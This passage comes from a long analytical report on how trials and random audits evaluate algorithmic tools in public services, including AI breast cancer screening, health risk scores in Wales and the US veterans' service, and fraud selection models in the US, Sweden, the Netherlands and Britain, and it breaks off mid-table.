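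Weighting can only balance what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist noticed something odd on an untagged scan and switched programs to enlarge it, the tag and the reader's name would not reveal that. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8% and concluded that no bias remained, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%. A range that wide is compatible with a bias more than half as large as the reported gain, and non-inferiority margins exist to prevent the error of treating such a result as proof of no difference. More reassuringly, the estimated gain hardly changed when they added women's age and breast density to the model.

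Overlap weighting also gives the most weight to radiologists who used both programs about equally. The estimate is therefore least informative about radiologists who avoided the AI, whose performance would matter a great deal if a government made its use compulsory.

PRAIM could have avoided most of these problems with little extra effort by randomly selecting which AI results to display, because the software had already analysed every woman's scan.

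### The dispute over overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. She may still have surgery and radiotherapy for it. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers have to infer the number by comparing groups.

Much of the worry concerns ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive and others never do. In PRAIM, radiologists detected 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. They detected 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without it, a difference that chance could explain. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore DCIS. Radiologists with AI also found more of the least aggressive invasive tumours and 29% fewer of the most aggressive ones. Finding fewer aggressive tumours is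 not what one would hope for from earlier detection, but the difference is only just statistically significant and is one of many subgroup comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is more optimistic about MASAI. It sees "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis" because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a cancer that would never have grown is small and has not spread, just like a dangerous one that radiologists catch early.

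MASAI's results leave the dispute open. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in total in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with the disease. The difference of 65 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. AI probably brought some of the extra diagnoses forward by about two years, because the next screening round would have caught those cancers, but others may be overdiagnoses.

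The rise in sensitivity also does not prove that the additional detections benefited women. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, no woman would have benefited, but measured sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338 ÷ 431), which is most of the reported improvement.

Later screening rounds can help show whether AI causes overdiagnosis. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in the next round, and the two groups' totals should converge. If the additional cancers are mostly harmless, the gap should persist. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told The ASCO Post that studies of future rounds and of cost-effectiveness would help show the long-term benefits and risks. The comparison works only while the control group is screened without AI. Once a programme introduces AI for everyone, radiologists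 will start finding the harmless cancers in the control group too, and the totals will converge whether or not AI causes overdiagnosis.

### National decisions and Britain's EDITH trial

MASAI gives better evidence than PRAIM that replacing the second reader with AI will not greatly increase the number of missed cancers. However, it tested one system in one part of Sweden, and its answer came almost five years after the first enrolment. PRAIM covered more sites and five makes of mammography equipment, and its software went through ten updates, as it would in ordinary service. Unlike MASAI, which used a fixed procedure, PRAIM let radiologists choose when to use the AI, and it showed that they may leave it off for the difficult scans where its alerts would matter most. A ministry that buys such a system should find out whether its radiologists do the same.

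In January 2025, Eisemann and colleagues called for urgent efforts to include AI in screening guidelines, although they had followed women for as little as 200 days and said that data on interval cancers would take two to three years. According to ScienceBlog, several Swedish and Danish programmes had adopted AI by early 2026, mainly because they were short of staff.

Britain has chosen to run its own trial first. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reported that the trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had earlier announced that the trial would start in April 2025 and test five AI systems. Four companies are now taking part.

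The trial, registered with ISRCTN as *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), is planned to include 660,000 women. It randomly assigns clinic days to one of three methods. On some days, two people read each scan as usual. On others, AI replaces the second reader. On the rest, AI sorts scans into those that need one reader and those that need two, much as in MASAI. Each site is also randomly assigned a company's AI system. Women can opt out.

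EDITH's two main outcomes are recalls and cancer detection. The researchers and representatives of patients and the public set the non-inferiority margin for recalls at 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women. The trial is designed to detect a gain of at least 1 cancer per 1,000 women, the size of the gain in MASAI. With about 220,000 women in each group, it should measure that gain to within roughly 0.5 cancers per 1,000, before allowing for similarities between women screened on the same day.

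An earlier test in the health service suggests that the sites will need to check their settings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a shadow test of Google's system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites. The new scans differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. Amsterdam probably needed to do the same before its live pilot, but did not.

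EDITH will also measure interval cancers, and more precisely than MASAI did. If AI makes no difference and British rates resemble Swedish ones, the upper confidence limit should be a rise of about 15%, compared with 33% for a trial of MASAI's size. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028 and British women are screened every three years, so the full count cannot be ready before late 2031. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the main analysis will come earlier, with only the recall and detection figures. With radiologists still scarce, the health service will then have to choose between waiting and relying on MASAI's result, which only narrowly met that trial's criterion. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

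## Health risk scores introduced in random order in Wales and the US veterans' service

In 2013 and 2014, 32 general practices in south Wales received software that scored every patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. In 2019, 140 American medical centres for military veterans had to widen their reviews of patients rated by another score as likely to overdose or attempt suicide. Every site was going to get the change, so neither study could keep a permanent comparison group. Researchers randomised most of the order in which sites got it. The Welsh team reported more emergency admissions and higher costs after the software arrived, and the American team reported fewer deaths. Both scores predate today's AI, but researchers now use the same trial design to test newer tools.

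### Telling the tool from the trend

Both studies were stepped-wedge trials. In this invented example of one, emergency admissions rise everywhere by one per 1,000 patients a month, and the score has no effect at all:

| Admissions per 1,000 patients | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10 | 11 (score) | 12 (score) | 13 (score) |
| Site B | 10 | 11 | 12 (score) | 13 (score) |
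| Site C | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 (score) |

In month 2, site A has 11 admissions per 1,000 patients with the score, and sites B and C have 11 without it. Comparing sites within the same month corrects the mistake an analyst would make by comparing each site with its own past. Site A averages 10 admissions before the score and 12 after it, site B 10.5 and 12.5, and site C 11 and 13, so the analyst would conclude that the score causes two more admissions per 1,000 patients at all three sites.

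The basic regression makes both comparisons at once:

$$Y_{it} = a_i + b_t + \theta X_{it} + e_{it}$$

*Y* is the outcome at site *i* in month *t*, *a* is the site's usual level, and *b* is whatever affects all sites in that month. *X* is 0 before the site has the score and 1 afterwards, *e* is random variation, and *θ* is the effect of the score. In the example *θ* is 0, but the estimate would be 2 if *b* were left out.

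The American analysis included a separate term for every month. The Welsh analysis reduced each patient's record to one rate before the software was introduced and one after, then adjusted for season and a general trend. The Welsh method is riskier because admissions jump during flu outbreaks and cold spells, which those adjustments can miss.

### More admissions in Wales

The Welsh software, PRISM, used 37 facts about a patient's past care, medical history and neighbourhood. It sorted each practice's patients into four groups: the 80% at lowest risk, the next 15%, the next 4.5% and the top 0.5%. Practices got two hours of training and could decide for themselves what to do with the scores. The trial, called PRISMATIC, covered 230,099 people. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, reported these results:

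| Per patient per year | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted change | Adjusted change on a log scale (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.161 | 0.167 | +0.005 | +0.011 (0.010 to 0.013) |
| Emergency department visits | 0.359 | 0.361 | +0.006 | +0.030 (0.028 to 0.032) |
| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | 1.72 | +0.035 | +0.055 (0.051 to 0.058) |
| Days in hospital | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.010 | +0.029 (0.026 to 0.031) |
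| Health service cost | £1,535 | £1,548 | +£76 (£46 to £106) | |

The paper describes the log-scale changes as increases of 1%, 3%, 5% and 3%. The software itself cost 11 pence per patient in the first year.

In the row for days in hospital, the adjusted change is oddly negative in ordinary units but positive on the log scale. The log scale may be the cause. The researchers turned each patient's admissions into a yearly rate *y* and analysed ln(1 + *y*), so that a few people with many admissions would not dominate the result. But patients spent an average of about 12 months in the phase with PRISM and about seven and a half in the phase without it. One admission in 12 months is a rate of 1, or 0.69 on the log scale, while one admission in seven and a half months is a rate of 1.6, or 0.96 on the log scale.

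Suppose 1,000 patients have 100 admissions a year in both phases, each involving a different person. The log-scale average is then

$$\text{without PRISM: } \frac{62.5 \times 0.96}{1{,}000} = 0.060 \qquad \text{with PRISM: } \frac{100 \times 0.69}{1{,}000} = 0.069$$

The average rises by about 0.01, nearly as much as the published effect, although nothing has changed. The researchers considered how many days each patient was at risk when they chose their adjustments, which may have removed some or all of this distortion. However, admissions in the two highest-risk groups show the same pattern as days in hospital, falling in ordinary units and rising on the log scale.

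The unequal phases also undermine a claim by NIHR, the public body that funded the trial. Its plain-English summary says PRISM raised the share of people with at least one emergency admission from 4.7% to 7.1%. But people observed for longer are more likely to have an admission, and at a constant rate, 4.7% in seven and a half months would become about 7.5% in 12 months.

The cost estimate doesn't depend on logarithms, but most of the £76 comes from the statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted gap is only £13. Snooks and colleagues cite figures for England that imply a cost of about £2,400 per emergency admission, so 0.005 more admissions would cost £12. The other adjusted increases, including 0.14 more days a year with some GP activity, would add £18 if each visit or day cost £100. The remaining £46 would have to come mainly from planned hospital stays, and there is no obvious reason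 why a score for emergency admissions would increase those.

The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. The researchers randomised 11 groups of practices, and their model allowed for permanent differences between practices but apparently not for practices drifting apart over time. PRISM clearly did not produce the large fall in admissions that its supporters hoped for, but the evidence that it caused a rise is much weaker than the published intervals suggest.

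### Unmet need, payments and missing services

Snooks and colleagues suspect that the scores alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at 18 of the practices for *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*. One GP said the practice had called people in to plan their care and "ended up admitting them" because they looked unwell.

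A second explanation is the money practices received. The Welsh government had begun paying them to list the 5% of patients at greatest risk, review a tenth of those patients and hold at least four meetings a year about their care. Practices in the trial were paid throughout but did not have to start reviewing patients until they had PRISM, so the score and the paid reviews arrived together. In their full report, *Predictive risk stratification model*, Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects, but respond that practices across Britain use such scores alongside payments. That is a good defence if a government wants to judge the score and payments together, but it doesn't help one that wants to keep the score and drop the payments.

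Practices also had little to offer the people they identified. Managers had planned to give them more access to community teams, but this never happened. One GP told Evans and colleagues that the reviews drew almost no response from district nurses. Another GP thought patients at medium risk would have benefited more, because those at highest risk were already getting all the help available.

All of these accounts concern the few patients whom practices reviewed, at most 0.5% of the total, but the increase seems to have happened among other patients. In ordinary units, adjusted admissions fell slightly in the two highest-risk groups and rose mainly among the 34,311 people in the second-lowest group, whom practices were not paid to review. An increase of 0.005 per patient means about 1,150 more admissions a year. One GP said in an interview that their practice made no more than one emergency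 referral to hospital a week. If that was typical, the 32 practices made about 1,660 a year, and doctors would have had to increase them by two-thirds to account for the rise. They would surely have noticed such an increase, yet most of them doubted that PRISM had affected admissions.

Staff rarely used PRISM. They logged in 260 times in total, or about eight times per practice, and only two practices reported using it regularly after the payment period ended. A distortion in the analysis, or a trend that the adjustment missed, is a more plausible explanation for the results than a large change in the care of people whom the doctors never reviewed.

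### When more admissions are a harm

Even a real increase in admissions would not necessarily have harmed patients. Admission exposes people to infection and loss of independence, and it uses beds that others need. But the score was meant to help doctors find problems such as untreated pneumonia and send those patients to hospital.

There were 9.25 deaths per 1,000 patients a year with PRISM and 9.58 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, before allowing for clustering and trends, runs from about 1.0 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 0.3 more, so a large increase is unlikely.

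Patients' own reports are harder to interpret. Snooks and colleagues reported better physical health with PRISM and slightly lower satisfaction. But in their table, the lowest-risk patients have the worst physical health scores and the highest-risk patients have the best, so the scale may have been reversed. If so, physical health got worse with PRISM. An overall measure of quality of life did not change.

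The trial could have come closer to an answer if doctors who did not know which phase each patient was in had reviewed a sample of admissions and judged whether each was necessary. Without such a review, the extra admissions are best counted as a burden with no demonstrated benefit.

### Mandatory reviews for veterans on opioids

The Veterans Health Administration runs hospitals and clinics for former American soldiers. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) is a dashboard that estimates the chance that a patient prescribed opioids will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. It bases this estimate on diagnoses, doses and past emergencies, and lists safety measures the patient has not yet received.

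In March 2018 the service ordered every centre to set up teams from several disciplines to review patients labelled "very high" risk. At first this meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, about the top 1%. In February 2019 one randomly chosen group of centres lowered the threshold to 6.09%, about the top 5%, and the rest followed in August. Researchers studied only the 44,042 patients between the two thresholds, because centres had to review everyone above the higher one throughout.

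Staff at every centre could see the dashboard before and after the change, so the trial did not test the score. For these patients, only the label and the requirement to review them changed. Reviewing the same number of patients chosen at random or by their own doctors might have worked just as well, but the trial had no comparison group to test this.

| Within 127 days | Before the wider mandate | After it | Adjusted result (95% confidence interval) |
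|---|---|---|---|
| Documented team review | 4.2% | 29.8% | Odds ratio 5.1 (3.6 to 7.2) |
| Any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | No significant change |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | Odds ratio 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

Patients also received about half a safety measure more on average, such as a kit of naloxone, which reverses an overdose.

An odds ratio of 0.78 would be a remarkable benefit, equivalent to a fall in the death rate from 6.7% to about 5.3%. But the unadjusted rates are almost equal, so the result depends on the adjustment for month, centre and patients' characteristics. Some adjustment was essential because many of the earlier patients were already taking opioids and at high risk when the trial began, while later ones had newly crossed the threshold, and these groups may differ in their risk of death. The six months from February to August 2019 were the only period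 in which some centres had the wider mandate and others did not.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The mandate led to reviews for about 26 more patients in every 100. If those reviews caused the whole fall of 1.4 percentage points, each one lowered the patient's risk of death by about 5.5 points (1.4 ÷ 0.256). For patients at average risk, that would mean preventing four deaths in five within four months. If the true effect were at the weak end of the confidence interval, 0.94, reviews would have to prevent about one death in five, which is still a lot but more believable. The label may also have prompted doctors to change prescriptions without recording a review.

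The researchers added mortality to their outcomes after the trial had started. They had a good reason, since the service records every death, but the more outcomes a trial has, the more likely it is that one will show a striking result by chance. The interval implies a *p*-value of about 0.008, which narrowly misses the strict 1-in-200 (0.005) standard for announcing a new causal effect. The reviews probably helped, but by less than the reported figure.

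The nine kinds of serious event, from falls to overdoses, show no such benefit. This may be because the service records these events only when a patient comes to it for care. If reviews bring patients into closer contact with doctors, the doctors will find and record more problems, which could hide a real improvement. The same could have happened in Wales.

*Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans*, a later observational study, examined 84,473 patients with scores just below the 6.09% threshold. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were less likely to die within six months than White patients with similar scores, partly because the groups differed in age. Black patients also had fewer recorded overdoses and suicide-related events. A single threshold therefore selects White patients at a higher actual risk of death than others. If reviews save lives, some White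 patients miss a review that they need more than some of the patients selected from other groups. Patients from those groups could instead be harmed at a lower level of risk if doctors respond by cutting pain relief too far. The trial's average effect does not show which of these problems matters more.

### The action attached to a score

PRISM predicted emergency admissions reasonably well, ranking a patient who later had one above a patient who did not about 75% of the time. Practices had no set procedure for acting on the scores and few services to call on. Veterans' centres had to bring together a team, check a list of safety measures and record the result.

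This suggests that the action attached to a score may matter more than its accuracy, although two trials with different patients, outcomes and health systems can't establish that. A more accurate score did no better in a recent emergency department trial. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that a machine-learning score ranked patients correctly about 84% of the time and predicted better than the standard scores. Doctors changed the treatment plan for one of the 644 patients whose score they received, and admissions and lengths of stay were similar whether or not they received the score.

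A government could test the idea by randomising the score and additional community nurses separately. Some sites would get only the score, some would get only the nurses, who would choose patients without it, some would get both, and some neither. With this design, Wales could have learned whether the score was useless or whether sites lacked the extra services to act on it.

### How random order can go wrong

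PRISMATIC counted a practice as having the software from the planned date, even if its training came later. Like any intention-to-treat analysis, this understates the software's effect when delivery is late. If a tool cuts admissions by 10% but is introduced three months late in a 12-month phase, the measured average reduction will be 7.5%.

Veterans' centres that changed later could learn from those that changed first, and some may have started reviewing more patients before they had to, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The wider mandate also strained staff, so early centres may have done worse reviews than later ones.

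**Effects that grow.** The basic regression assumes that a tool has its full effect at once. Suppose admissions at the three sites would stay at 10 per 1,000, and a score prevents none in its first month at a site, two in its second and four in its third:

| Admissions per 1,000 patients | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10 | 10 (score) | 8 (score) | 6 (score) |
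| Site B | 10 | 10 | 10 (score) | 8 (score) |
| Site C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 (score) |

The score never causes an admission, yet the regression estimates that it adds one per 1,000 patients. In month 4, the regression compares site C, which has just received the score, with sites A and B, where the score is already working. Site C looks worse in this comparison, so the regression wrongly attributes the difference to the score. Analysts can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each month since a site switched, but this requires more data. The problem could realistically occur with health scores, because a review may uncover illness in the first month and prevent an emergency a year later.

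Officials who believe in a tool will want the remaining sites to have it sooner. If a minister gave site C the score in month 3, only month 2 would be left for comparing sites with and without it. England made no such comparison when it committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 for practices to find and manage high-risk patients. More than 95% of practices took part. Snooks and colleagues note that a planned national evaluation never happened.

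The order in Wales was also not fully random, because the practices of two GPs who had been hired to promote PRISM went first. Only 32 of the 77 practices invited had volunteered, so the rest might have used the software even less.

### PRISMATIC 2 and trials of newer AI

Wales halted its planned rollout after the trial. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, say this saves an estimated £220 million a year. The figure appears to be the trial's cost increase of £72 per patient multiplied by the Welsh population of about three million, so it is no more reliable than the trial's cost result. They also report that health services in South-West England have introduced a new AI tool for the same purpose.

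Their new study, PRISMATIC 2, uses England's rollout as a natural experiment. About 205 areas approved such scores at different times, and the researchers plan to look for changes in admissions around those dates, using data from 2010 to 2021. The longer period could reveal benefits that take years to appear. But areas chose when to approve the scores, perhaps in response to rising admissions, and doctors may not have used the scores after approval.

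The study should also help explain any increase. *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* (Snooks, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to compare how ill patients were when GPs sent them to hospital before and after the scores were introduced. The later patients should be less ill on average if doctors lowered their threshold for sending people to hospital, and about as ill as before if doctors found neglected illness. The project was due to end in July 2025, but its PRIME Centre Wales web page, also titled *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, still listed no results in June 2026.

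In South Korea, four hospitals have finished a stepped-wedge trial of an AI system that warns of cardiac arrest on general wards. An earlier study shows why a trial was needed. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,906 patients who set off an alert. Among those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the others. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would count as not reassessed or treated. This makes a prompt response look protective even if it has no effect. Staff may also have had unrecorded reasons for choosing whom to see.

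Randomising the date each hospital gets the system avoids both problems, because the comparison no longer depends on how staff responded. But with only four hospitals, an unrelated change at one could noticeably shift the result. According to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, recruitment ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit their first results in 2027.

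*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned nationwide trial in Brazil that would randomise whole cities. Doctors at public, private and charitable clinics would first read chest X-rays as usual and later read them with AI. Randomising by city should limit spillover between colleagues, but an epidemic or a new hospital could change results across a whole city at once. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* describes another trial, in which hospitals will introduce automated screening for loss of brain function after severe injury in random order over 30 months. The long schedule gives slow effects time to appear, but officials may lose patience before it ends.

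## Random audits as a check on fraud and tax selection

Tax and welfare agencies can test a selection system while using it everywhere, by running random audits alongside the investigations it triggers. In the United States and Sweden, researchers and journalists used such audits to examine whether some groups faced more investigations because they had made more mistakes. Dutch and British agencies had less evidence of this kind, so less is known about their systems' errors.

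### Estimating what a system missed

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 (5%) are wrong. A model selects 5,000 claims, and investigators find errors in 1,000 of them. The agency learns that 20% of the model's picks were right, but not how many errors remain among the 95,000 claims that nobody opened. There are 4,000, but its records would look the same if there were 400 or 40,000. This is the selective labels problem again, with investigation playing the role that release plays in bail decisions.

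A random sample of 1,000 claims should contain about 50 errors, which gives an estimate for all the claims:

$$5\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1{,}000}} = 5\% \pm 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The agency can now estimate that there are between about 3,650 and 6,350 errors in total, and that the model caught between 16% and 27% of them. It can also estimate that claims the model picked are three to five times as likely to be wrong as claims drawn at random.

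Without random audits, an agency may train each new model only on cases the previous model selected. If the old model never selected self-employed people, the new one has no examples of their errors and will probably fail to select them too.

Comparing groups requires a larger sample than estimating one overall rate. If half of the 1,000 claimants are women and 5% of each sex made an error, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes is 2.7 percentage points. Women's true error rate could be 50% higher than men's without the audit detecting the difference.

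### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. The study covered 148 million returns from 2014, about 780,000 of which the IRS had audited.

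Turning these probabilities into audit rates is harder than it sounds. In this invented example, a researcher knows that 80% of the taxpayers in neighbourhood X and 20% of those in neighbourhood Y are Black, but not who is who. Only the last row is visible:

| Audits | Neighbourhood X | Neighbourhood Y |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 288 of 8,000 (3.6%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Other taxpayers | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) | 80 of 8,000 (1.0%) |
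| Everyone | 320 of 10,000 (3.2%) | 140 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

The true audit rates are 3.48% for Black taxpayers and 1.12% for others, a gap of 2.36 points. One method counts everyone in X as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of another, and does the reverse in Y. This gives rates of 2.84% and 1.76%, a gap of 1.08 points, which is too small because the method assumes race makes no difference within a neighbourhood. The other method draws a line through the two neighbourhoods' audit rates and extends it to places that are 0% and 100% Black. The rate rises by 1.8 points as the Black share rises from 20% to 80%, so the estimated gap is 3.0 points. This is too large because everyone in X faces more audits, and the method attributes all of that increase to race.

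The true gap lies between the two methods' estimates if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if, within each race, it audits people with higher probabilities more often. Elzayn and colleagues tested both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina's voter register, which records race. Both held for taxpayers as a whole. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

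Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The researchers used 71,878 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014 to test whether larger underpayments by Black claimants could justify the gap. Black claimants tended to underreport more tax, but even among claimants who underreported similar amounts, the IRS audited Black claimants more often.

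The random audits also let the researchers simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit, since they knew what an audit of each return would find. With the number of audits unchanged, the rates among claimants would have been:

| How the IRS selects returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
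| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The IRS's main programme for these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. Many overclaims involve a child who does not qualify, an error that was more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest underpayments came from people hiding business income, who were disproportionately not Black. So a large part of the disparity came from the decision about what to look for, which an accuracy test of the selection formula would not have covered.

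Audits aimed at overclaimed credits find more money per dollar spent, which is a practical argument for the IRS's choice. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Given the mix of returns in the simulations, the average audit would cost about $345 and find about $10,200 if the IRS pursued all underpayments. If it pursued credits, the average audit would cost about $33 and find about $5,100 in overclaimed credits. That is roughly $30 found per dollar spent in the first case and $150 in the second. But these figures leave out the cost to claimants. The IRS usually freezes the refund during an audit, and people who do not answer its letters generally lose the credit.

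The IRS supplied the data, and one of its economists was among the researchers. After an early version of the study appeared in January 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings were consistent with the study's. That September he promised substantially fewer audits by mail of people claiming the credit. The IRS had been auditing them heavily since a political deal in 1997, about 25 years before anyone measured the disparity this closely.

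### Parental benefit checks in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning to choose benefit claims for investigation in 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. One model scored parents who claimed benefits for days off work with a sick child. In 2018 an independent supervisory body, the ISF, concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the finding and refused to give journalists the data, but the ISF gave it to them.

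The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and chance had selected 1,047. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* compares how the model treated different groups:

| Comparison | Chance of selection | Chance of selection if the claim had no mistakes | Chance that a selection was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women v men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
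| Foreign v Swedish background | about 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree v degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below v above the median | about 3 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

Among people with correct claims, those with a foreign background were therefore much more likely to be investigated than those with a Swedish background. But the model's selections were right more often for people with a foreign background. As in Amsterdam, whether the model seems fair depends on the measure used.

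For women, Lighthouse Reports relies on the random sample, in which they made no more mistakes than men, but this is weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems. The sample contained about 460 men and 590 women, so if 20% of each group made mistakes, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points. A larger problem is that the model selected only about one claimant in 190. A random sample of 1,047 would include only five or six people with scores that high, far too few to show whether women were more common among the claims most likely to be wrong. In the American audits, Black claimants underreported more on average but were less common among the very largest underpayments, so averages can mislead here.

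The agency could have settled the matter by releasing larger and newer samples, but it refused to release any, saying that they would help fraudsters. It told the journalists that being selected needlessly is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. That is hard to accept, since an investigation can itself be a burden and the agency had written its own test for equal treatment. The test is also lenient, because a group fails the first step only if its share of the model's selections is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have selected 3.5 women for every man and passed.

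Fraud is also hard to measure with random samples. Caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of the applications in a sample that Försäkringskassan used to estimate fraud. They did not investigate whether the parents had meant to cheat. The agency counted an application as fraud if it had two or more wrong days, as nearly a quarter of the faulty applications did. A threshold of four days would have lowered that share to about 6%. The agency's report *Bidragsbrott* (2025) still put the annual cost of people exploiting this benefit at about 800 million kronor.

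The journalists published their findings in November 2024, 11 years after the agency began using such models. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the authority's decision of 18 November, closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped to check whether the model complied with the European Union's AI law, and that it had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now report absences directly. Matching a claim against an employer's record can reveal a mistake without predicting anything about the parent, although Robodebt showed that such records need checking too.

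### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and sends inspectors to the homes of some who may actually live with them. It ranked students by type of education, distance to their parents' address, and age, giving higher risk scores to those who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based these criteria on "experience and common sense" and had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO never evaluated how the algorithm worked.

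DUO had no data on students' origins. Journalists reported in 2023 that its inspectors mostly targeted students with a migration background, but the early evidence relied on surnames and personal assessments. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the algorithm and ordered DUO to pick students only at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. He also commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC, and DUO commissioned one from Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias.

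In May 2024 the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, gave DUO and Algorithm Audit the data on students' origins that DUO lacked. The data covered each stage of the selection process in five separate years and contained only group totals, so neither organization learned any individual's background. The figures covered more than 300,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*, and confirmed the disparity. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when the algorithm had rated the risk as low. The score therefore probably does not fully explain the disparity, and staff who chose among the scored students may have widened it.

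Auditors can also look for bias without data on origin. A clustering program sorts people by ordinary characteristics and searches for the cluster that a system treats worst. In the DUO data, students in the worst-treated cluster were more often in vocational education and lived close to their parents, which fits the groups that official figures later showed were disadvantaged. This can help an agency decide where to look, but someone still has to find out who is in the cluster.

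The statistics office's figures show whom DUO selected, but not whether these students broke the rules more often. Dijkgraaf's random checks could help to answer that if DUO had the results matched to students' origins in the same way. However, in the example of 100,000 claims, checking only at random would find a quarter as many errors for the same number of investigations.

The government accepted the findings and apologised in spring 2024, more than ten years after the earliest of these checks. "This shouldn't have happened", said Dijkgraaf (Erasmus Magazine, *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*). A state commission has since advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services (Erasmus Magazine, *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*).

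### Benefit advances in Britain

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Since 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to pay. DWP analysed the model's fairness in February 2024 and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the public learned of this only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law.

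DWP itself published the next analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused the advance:

| Comparison | Chance of referral | Chance that staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|
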